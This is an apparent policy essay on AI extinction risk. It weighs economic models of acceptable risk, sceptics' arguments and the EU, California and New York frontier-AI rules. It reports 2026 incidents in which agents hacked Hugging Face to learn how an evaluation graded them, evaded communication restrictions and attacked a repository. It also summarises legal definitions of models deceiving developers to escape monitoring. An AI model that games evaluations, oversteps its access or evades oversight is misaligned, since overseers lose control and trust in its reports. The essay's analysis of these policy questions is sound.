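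If only living people count, the loss from extinction is capped at the value of all their lives, so Weitzman's infinite expected loss has little bearing on AI policy. His more modest point, that being unsure of a probability is no reason to treat it as zero, is still useful. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the risk is 10%, and otherwise no risk, should use 1% in the calculation.

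### How much risk faster growth is worth

So far the benefits of AI have appeared only as a cost of regulation. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs them directly. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g but carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Let v(c) be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI is worth having as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, so people should stop when

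v(c) = g / δ.

For Americans today v(c), the value of a year of life relative to average consumption, is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. Jones sets growth at 10% a year and the risk of extinction at 1%, which puts the stopping point at a v(c) of 10. As people grow richer, they value a year of life more relative to consumption, so v(c) eventually reaches 10.

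How soon that happens depends on how much people gain from extra wealth. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. People would then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the stopping point falls to 5. Americans have already passed that point, so they should not use AI at all.

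Most economists assume that well-being levels off more quickly with wealth than logarithmic utility implies. They describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however wealthy people become. At γ = 2, people would use AI for only four and a half years and accept a 4% risk of extinction.

In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk taken when AI is adopted. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if growth without AI is 2% a year. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate from other causes.

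| Risk aversion (γ) | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth is not worth much risk to people who are already comfortable. Poorer people have more to gain and might reasonably accept more danger. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, that the people who run AI companies might too, because entrepreneurs may be unusually tolerant of risk. This is an argument for rules as well as caution, because a company that risks everyone's lives keeps much of the profit if it succeeds but bears only a tiny part of the loss if it fails.

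Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter limit. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing between a world where people stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75% a year, and a world where AI takes over all important decisions and growth reaches 30%. If the AI turns out to be misaligned, everyone dies at once. Writing W₀ for total well-being without the takeover and W₁ for well-being after a successful one, the highest acceptable probability of extinction is

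p = 1 − W₀ / W₁.

With a risk aversion of 1.5 and future well-being discounted at 3% a year, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% risk of extinction. The planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept a risk of up to about 45%.

The 0.28% limit on acceptable extinction risk is not a good basis for policy, because it depends on an implausible value of life. The figures in the paper's tables are consistent only if present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life stops being worth living. At a risk aversion of 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones uses six times. With Jones's value, the same comparison gives an acceptable risk of about 16%, so a planner might go ahead even at a 10% risk of extinction.

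Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because an economy growing by 30% a year would make up the loss in about seven years.

### Lives lost by waiting

The most serious objection to slowing down, shown in the last column of Jones's table, is that if AI would cure cancer and heart disease, people will die waiting for it. Jones explains that cures have such a large effect because they are "in the same units" as extinction. Extra money matters less and less to people who are already rich, but a lower chance of dying does not lose value in the same way.

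In his figures, AI cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, so each year without it adds 0.5 percentage points to the average person's chance of dying. By this rough test, a one-year pause saves lives on balance among people now alive only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. That is hard to do if the total risk is 1%, because the pause would have to remove more than half of it, but much easier if the total is 10%.

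The test overstates the harm of delay in several ways. It counts a death at 85 the same as a death at 5, although disease mostly kills the old and extinction would kill everyone. It also assumes that cures arrive as soon as companies deploy the AI, with no time for clinical trials. Some medical progress doesn't require the most dangerous systems, since researchers already use specialised AI to predict the shapes of proteins and look for drugs. A rule that applied only to the most capable general-purpose models would delay fewer cures than a ban on AI research.

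The choice in Jones's second model is also between using AI now and never using it. He acknowledges that it may be best to wait until safety research has reduced the risk. People would then lose a few years of the benefits and keep the rest.

Caring more about future generations can justify accepting a higher risk of extinction. When Jones gives the future more weight and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because people born later would live longer too. If AI does not reduce the death rate, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk.

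### What the money would buy

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is again measured in years of consumption, but now covers a whole remaining lifetime, so it is $10 million divided by $56,000, or about 180. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, multiplying the three gives 1.8% for the right-hand side, which implies spending a little under 2% of income.

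Jones's full model gives much larger amounts. It assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of which no amount of spending can remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was very low or the spending did little good.

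However, the 15.8% figure fails a simple check of costs against benefits. At an average income of $85,000, the spending comes to about $134,000 per person over ten years. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. Jones's equations seem to compare one year's cost with ten years' benefits. If both were counted over the same period, even the first dollar of his programme would bring only about 40 cents of benefit to people now alive.

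Safety measures may still be a good investment, because Jones's assumption about them is so pessimistic. He supposes that spending a full year of American output, roughly $29 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the risk. He chose that figure for illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. Testing a dangerous model before its release might reduce the risk far more per dollar, or it might not reduce it at all if the model can hide its abilities.

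The objection that spending may not work is the hardest to answer with economics, because a policy that has no effect is not worth its cost, however highly we value life. The best reply is that governments can begin with cheap measures, see whether they work and expand the ones that do. This is a better argument for research, testing and monitoring than for a long and expensive halt to AI development.

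Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP. The comparison shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a small risk of death, but not that they chose the right amount. Jones concedes that few people think they did.

### Counting only people now alive

Another objection is that this way of reasoning could justify anything. Yudkowsky called the problem Pascal's mugging, and Bostrom later wrote it up as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a fortune tomorrow. Pascal is almost certain the man is lying, but the mugger can keep raising the offer until even a tiny chance of getting it is worth more than the wallet. Someone who warns of extinction might similarly win any argument by claiming a large enough loss.

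Humanity could have trillions of descendants. If the calculation includes all of them, almost any reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs almost any cost to people alive today. Shulman and Thornley say that this argument "overshoots". It could lead a government to cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies, whose residents would train to restart civilisation, and voters would not tolerate that for long.

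Counting only the living removes most of the problem, because it limits the possible loss. If all American lives together are worth $4,400 trillion, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them is worth about $4,400 to the entire country, so a chance that small could not justify a large payment. The worked example also avoids minuscule probabilities. Its policy reduces each person's risk by 1 in 10,000 a year, which is about the size of risk that economists study when they estimate the value of a statistical life.

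Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for action still holds under this restriction. They consider disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, and combine published estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. By their calculation, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years. They then propose a package of precautions costing less than $400 billion and assume that it reduces the probability of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points.

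On those assumptions, the package saves at least 181,500 American lives on average. Even at a low value of $7 million per life, and after a steep discount for the ten-year wait, the benefit is $646 billion. About 80% of that, $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive. The package therefore passes the test without counting foreigners or anyone not yet born.

The calculation is less informative about AI than it first appears. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The 0.1-point reduction is also Shulman and Thornley's judgement about the whole package, supported by an illustration rather than a measurement.

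Still, their figures can be used to calculate how likely an AI policy must be to prevent a catastrophe to justify its cost. If only Americans now alive are counted, a $10 billion programme would need a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing one, and a halt to AI development that cost the country $1 trillion would need a chance of about 1 in 500.

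## The argument against making law for this risk now

Most opponents of legislating now believe either that a costly rule would not work or that ordinary policy would reduce the danger more cheaply. Few of them say that catastrophe is impossible. Some are libertarians who distrust regulators, while others are critics of the AI companies who want more regulation, but aimed at different harms.

### Waiting until regulators know more

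John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argues that lawmakers should wait to legislate until they understand AI better, because its benefits are certain while experts dispute its existential risk. He still wants governments to act in the meantime. His paper *Accelerating AI* (2010) proposed that they support research into safe AI, because a ban in one country would leave others free to keep developing AI.

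*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes a similar case from history. Breakthroughs from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation. Dickinson argues that the resulting laws protect established companies, discourage experiments and replace long-standing legal principles with specialised rules that fail easily. But older principles such as negligence mostly work by imposing liability after an accident, so they suit risks like elevator accidents much better than the risk of extinction.

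McGinnis's comparison also involves largely different systems. The certain benefits come from AI that already exists, while the existential risk comes mainly from systems that nobody has built yet, whose benefits are uncertain too. A law that applied only to future systems would leave the existing benefits in place.

The case for waiting depends on lawmakers learning what rules are needed early enough to pass them before the danger arrives. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* disputes that they will. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has favoured transparency rules first and stricter ones later, once the disclosures show what is needed. But ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. Amodei expected "powerful AI" within a year or two, so a second law that took as long as the first would come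 too late. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, adds that delay gives a new set of billionaires time to become rich enough to influence the rules.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose a compromise in which governments avoid overregulating in the short term while building the capacity to act later. They think some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. This is more convincing than the case for simply waiting, but it only works if governments do build that capacity.

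### The cost of precaution

Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin object to precaution itself. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, they argue that rules based on speculative harms make AI more expensive and less useful, so fewer people benefit from it. They think most innovations do much more good than harm, so they prefer an "innovation principle", under which governments let new technologies go ahead and deal with specific problems as they appear.

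This line of argument continued despite the events of 2026. In *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute on 14 September, days after Coxon's resignation, Huddleston (2026) wrote that there were better ways to balance the risks than "shutting down innovation". Reason's *Is AI going to wipe out humanity?* (2026) predicted that measures to slow AI would produce lawsuits against AI companies and little else of use. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) compared the alarm to the pandemic.

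The innovation principle depends on people being able to correct their mistakes. They can do so in most uses of AI, for example by fixing a biased hiring program, but they could not undo extinction, so the principle offers little guidance on that risk. It is still a good argument for keeping any rule narrow.

Many policymakers fear that safety rules would let a rival country get ahead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling oversight to win the AI race. Abiri accepts that AI creates real security problems but argues that they call for stronger regulation.

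### Policy without a reliable probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University reject the probability estimates on which much of the debate relies. Their 2024 essay *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* examines how such estimates could be made. Insurers price car accidents by counting past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past AI extinctions to count. Astronomers can use physics to estimate the danger from asteroids, but there is no comparable theory of AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement. Success in forecasting elections is weak evidence that someone can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a 0.01% risk, because testing that ability would take a very large number of similar events.

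They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a doctor interprets an MRI scan better than an eight-year-old does, but that their opinions about a coming apocalypse may deserve equal weight.

This objection holds only if a law needs a credible estimate of the risk. Supporters of regulation can reply that governments prepare for nuclear war without one. Low estimates are also no better founded than high ones, so a decision to do nothing rests on a guess too. The objection is strong against multiplying a 10% guess by the value of every human life to justify a trillion-dollar halt, but much weaker against requiring tests of dangerous models, which could be worth the cost even if the risk were low. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree,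 since they favour policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that ordinary institutions will have time to adapt. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, counts even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". It distinguishes inventing a new AI method from turning it into products, and both from people's decisions to use those products, and each step takes time. A hospital, for example, has to test a new model, retrain staff and satisfy regulators before relying on it for diagnoses. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest effects to take decades. They think people will stay in control and that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI. They consider superintelligence, as it is usually described,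 an incoherent idea.

If they are right, drastic controls would do harm for no benefit. They would also make ordinary problems such as inequality worse.

Slow adoption by institutions such as hospitals does not protect anyone from criminals, who can use a new model without reorganising first. Kapoor and Narayanan addressed this problem in May 2026 in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson had argued that AI is different because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee. He thought this could justify "extraordinary" government action, such as preventing companies from selling a model.

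Kapoor and Narayanan use three tests of how extraordinary an intervention is:

- It restricts an activity because of predicted harm, when nobody has yet demonstrated the harm.
- It burdens companies whose products someone else might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these tests an intervention meets, the stronger the justification it needs. This argument does not rule out all precaution, and under it, export controls on chips count as modest.

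Their practical objection is that controls would not keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands for long. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They think AI would be harder to contain, because it has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium and because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. A single discovery that made training cheaper could defeat the controls.

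Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that governments invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. This includes paying experts to report security flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power grids use AI to test their defences against hacking. Governments could also screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to guard against engineered viruses. These measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the internet survived early computer worms, and teenagers who could bring down major websites, because people built better defences rather than restricting access to computers.

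Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) gives the most direct reply, that resilience is "meaningless if humanity goes extinct" because nobody would be left to recover. This is too sweeping for misuse, since resilience measures such as DNA screening might stop an attack that would otherwise have caused extinction. The reply is much stronger for loss of control, where the defenders might face a system more capable than they are.

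Resilience also has to be built before it can protect anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States has invested too little in it and that the federal government is bad at the coordination it requires. In May 2026 they complained that the government had not taken concrete action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the debate support. A fair comparison of controls and resilience would therefore treat both as imperfect.

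### How the 2026 incidents changed the sceptics' case

Kapoor and Narayanan revised their views in September 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents had used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and had attacked a software repository. AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment, while security professionals thought OpenAI had neglected basic precautions.

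Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, side mainly with the security professionals but think both groups have a point. They say that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that companies will need better methods as agents improve. They expect extra money to do more good in control than in alignment. They also want governments to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they propose standards for how the companies organise themselves. These are proposals for new policy now, so the most prominent sceptics of extinction risk no longer oppose everything that those who believe in the risk want.

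They also list three mistakes. They paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, before anyone has adopted it. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how uneven AI progress is, which allowed hacking ability to advance faster than they expected. The second mistake damages their original argument most, because people stay in control of a normal technology only if the companies that build it take steps to control it.

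They still believe that AI progress is continuous and that problems will therefore become visible while they are small. They think the incidents support this, since the agents were far from causing serious harm, hid their actions badly and provoked a fierce public reaction. However, investigators are more likely to find agents that hide badly, so finding several of them is only weak evidence that no agent has hidden well.

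Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that they had tried to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving normally. They reject a sudden takeoff in AI abilities, so one would count heavily against them, as would serious harm from an AI agent with no smaller incidents beforehand. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that events have already falsified some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. But their thesis is harder to refute because *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes its core as a way of understanding how technology and society interact, not any particular forecast.

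AI might not be safe even if it advances gradually. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

### Present harms

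Other critics think that talk of extinction takes attention from people AI is already harming. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the policy debate that September, as they had about once a year since the 2023 pause letter. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) wrote that AI's problems are multiplying but that none involves "a digital demon that kills us all".

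Some of these critics are among the AI companies' toughest opponents. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, represents plaintiffs in eight of the 142 American copyright lawsuits over AI. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) accepts that AI agents can break out of their containers, and thinks alignment failures could cause a catastrophe. But he complains that stories about rogue AI designing a supervirus do not lead to realistic policy. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) similarly criticises Coxon for not saying what people should do about the danger.

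This argument assumes that concern about one danger reduces concern about the other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested that in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In their survey experiments, reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The experiments do not settle the matter, because legislators' time is scarcer than public concern. Still, much of the same law could address both dangers. Liability for what AI agents do, for example, would help victims of hacking today and give companies a reason to keep control of stronger systems.

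Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that governments will eventually have to deal with existential risk, but puts more urgent harms first because general intelligence seemed remote. In July 2025 it found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician.

This argument depends on there being plenty of time. Kapoor and Narayanan have admitted that they underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking, which is a reason to be wary of that assumption. Present harms may still deserve priority, but a forecast that general intelligence is far off is a weak reason for giving them priority.

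Brookings' own emphasis had shifted by September 2026. *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* collected its scholars' views on which regulatory actions are necessary. That month, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued for going beyond self-regulation so that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. The older question of whether existential fears were overshadowing immediate threats was still open, and Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan discussed it in a 2026 Brookings podcast, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*

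### Corporate interest

In September 2026, critics again suspected that fear of AI was good for business. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, wrote that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and serve the industry's need for investment. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story the industry itself has imposed.

Ball's account conflicts with the history, because Turing raised the possibility of machines taking control decades before these companies existed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the current debate to the science fiction of the 1990s and call it a scandal that this vision still shapes policy. But the idea could still be right even if it came from fiction or helps to sell shares.

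Duncan (2026) anticipates this reply in *Who Owns the Machines?* and writes that "a reference check is not an ad hominem". It is reasonable to examine who is making a claim that outsiders can't easily check. But if the companies' motives are suspect, that is a reason to distrust their assurances of safety as well as their warnings. It is also a reason for independent testing and for rules that the companies do not write.

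### Concentration of power

Duncan worries more that a handful of companies will use the alarm to keep everyone else out of AI. A large developer can afford lawyers and safety tests that a start-up or a university can't. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* raises the same objection in an interview with AI safety expert David Krueger. It adds that American controls on AI might violate the constitutional protection of free speech because AI systems are code and information.

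This argument assumes that power would stay dispersed without regulation. Power is already concentrated at the frontier, because few companies can afford the necessary computing hardware. A rule that covered only those companies would put no direct burden on small competitors, but it could still favour the incumbents if it kept new companies out or banned freely downloadable models.

The danger of governments misusing their power over technology is harder to dismiss. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations relaxed the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They see the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as a recent warning. A government that can refuse a licence on safety grounds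 might also use that power to punish a company it dislikes.

Clear criteria and appeals to a court would reduce the danger of abuse, and they are easier to write into a law passed in advance than into emergency orders issued after a disaster. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect that governments which neglect resilience will end up taking extraordinary measures. They ask supporters of strong controls how far they would go, including whether they would ban downloadable models, require approval for every release or restrict researchers from moving between countries. Licensing a few large developers would not require all of these powers, but a lasting worldwide ban on superintelligence might.

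## The argument for step-by-step regulation: the rules in Europe and the United States

Most present law takes a middle course between leaving developers alone and forbidding powerful models until someone proves them safe. The European Union, California and New York require the developers of the most capable models to look for catastrophic dangers, plan how to deal with them and report serious incidents. Legislators can tighten these duties as models become more capable. The US federal government has so far relied mostly on voluntary agreements, although members of Congress have proposed measures ranging from reporting duties to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

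### Why begin with disclosure

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill and asked a group of academics what the state should do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest case so far for regulating AI step by step. It notes that there is no rigorous science of testing AI models yet, and that experts disagree about how likely severe and irreversible harm is. Nobody could write a standard for keeping an AI model under control that is as precise as a strength standard for bridges, which engineers can write because they know what makes bridges fall down.

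The companies hold much of the missing evidence, so waiting would not fill this gap by itself. Bommasani and colleagues found that developers reveal too little about their data, security, tests before release and the effects of their models afterwards, so they recommend rules that generate evidence. Companies would publish information to a common standard and report harmful incidents to the government. Outside researchers could test models without fear of a lawsuit, and employees could report dangers without losing their jobs. The incident reports would show which problems existing agencies can handle and which require new legal powers.

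Bommasani and colleagues do not want governments to wait until people are harmed before regulating. They count simulations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. They also warn that early decisions about a technology are hard to reverse, as the history of the internet shows. Any numerical threshold for deciding which companies a rule covers will be imperfect, so they want legislators to be able to change the number or replace the measure.

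European legislators built similar flexibility into the AI Act, adopted in 2024. In its preamble, they describe training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as a rough indicator of what the model can do. Developers have to set aside computing power in advance, so a company knows before training ends whether its model will pass a threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change that threshold without a new law. The Act also leaves most of the technical detail to a code of practice, which is quicker to revise than a statute.

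The code's drafters invoked the precautionary principle for dangers that cannot be fully assessed because the data are too poor. They want developers to consider where AI research is heading as well as what present models can do.

Disclosure is also cheap compared with a halt, though it helps only if governments act in time on what they learn.

### The EU AI Act

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk, the EU's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The rules cover any company that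 puts such a model on the EU market, and those based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. (Models that anyone can freely download and modify are exempt from some of this, but not if they pose a systemic risk.) For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

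- The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks that could come from developing, selling or using the model.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

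These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the developer withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

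The main amendment to the Act since 2024 postpones the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps employers choose staff. These rules include the requirement for a stop button. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to move the start date for most of these systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The 10^25 threshold and the four duties in Article 55 did not change.

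### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is only a few sentences long, so developers needed something more specific to follow. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission by other adequate means that it meets its legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

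That chapter lists four risks that every signatory has to assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

The drafters define loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They list possible sources, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals and AI that improves other AI. Druzin and colleagues describe much the same mechanisms.

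Each signatory writes a safety framework, which is its plan for testing models for dangerous abilities and acting on the results. The company has to say in advance how much risk it would find unacceptable, usually by describing what a dangerous model could do, and when it expects to build such a model. It then tests each model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for error. If it isn't, the company has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. In most cases the company also has to bring in qualified outside evaluators. One exception is when the model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe.

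The company therefore sets its own limit, but it has to justify it to the AI Office in writing. It sends the office its framework and, for each model, a report on the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead.

The deadline for a first incident report depends on what happened. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious security breach. Such a breach could be the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or the model copying its own weights to another machine. The deadline is ten days if the model may have caused someone's death and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

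### California

The bill that Newsom vetoed, SB 1047, went well beyond disclosure. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it for models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year. If a violation caused harm, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence.

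Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether people were using them in risky settings, although a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that he rewrote the bill to include the findings of the academics' report. The legislature then narrowed it further to meet opponents' concerns. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue at which the full duties begin from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney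 general's power to redefine which developers the law covers. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, gives the final text, which creates two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). A large frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

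The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The incident has to involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
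- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Extinction would obviously qualify, but so would a disaster on the scale of a plane crash.

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it uses, how it involves outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also cover how the company manages the risk from models its own staff use, including the risk that a model will get around their oversight. The company must review the framework every year and publish any important change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

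When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The summaries sent to the office are confidential, as are incident reports.

All frontier developers, including small ones, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. One kind of critical incident, which requires no injury, occurs when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

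The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or their managers. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for these fines.

The California legislature let each company largely decide what its safety framework contains. In its analysis of an earlier version, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards. But a large developer that fails to follow its own framework now breaks the law, whereas companies were previously free to abandon such promises.

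SB 53 also prepares for later steps. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. In the law's opening section, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that it may then need to legislate again.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, started out stricter than SB 53. The version legislators passed in June 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

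Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

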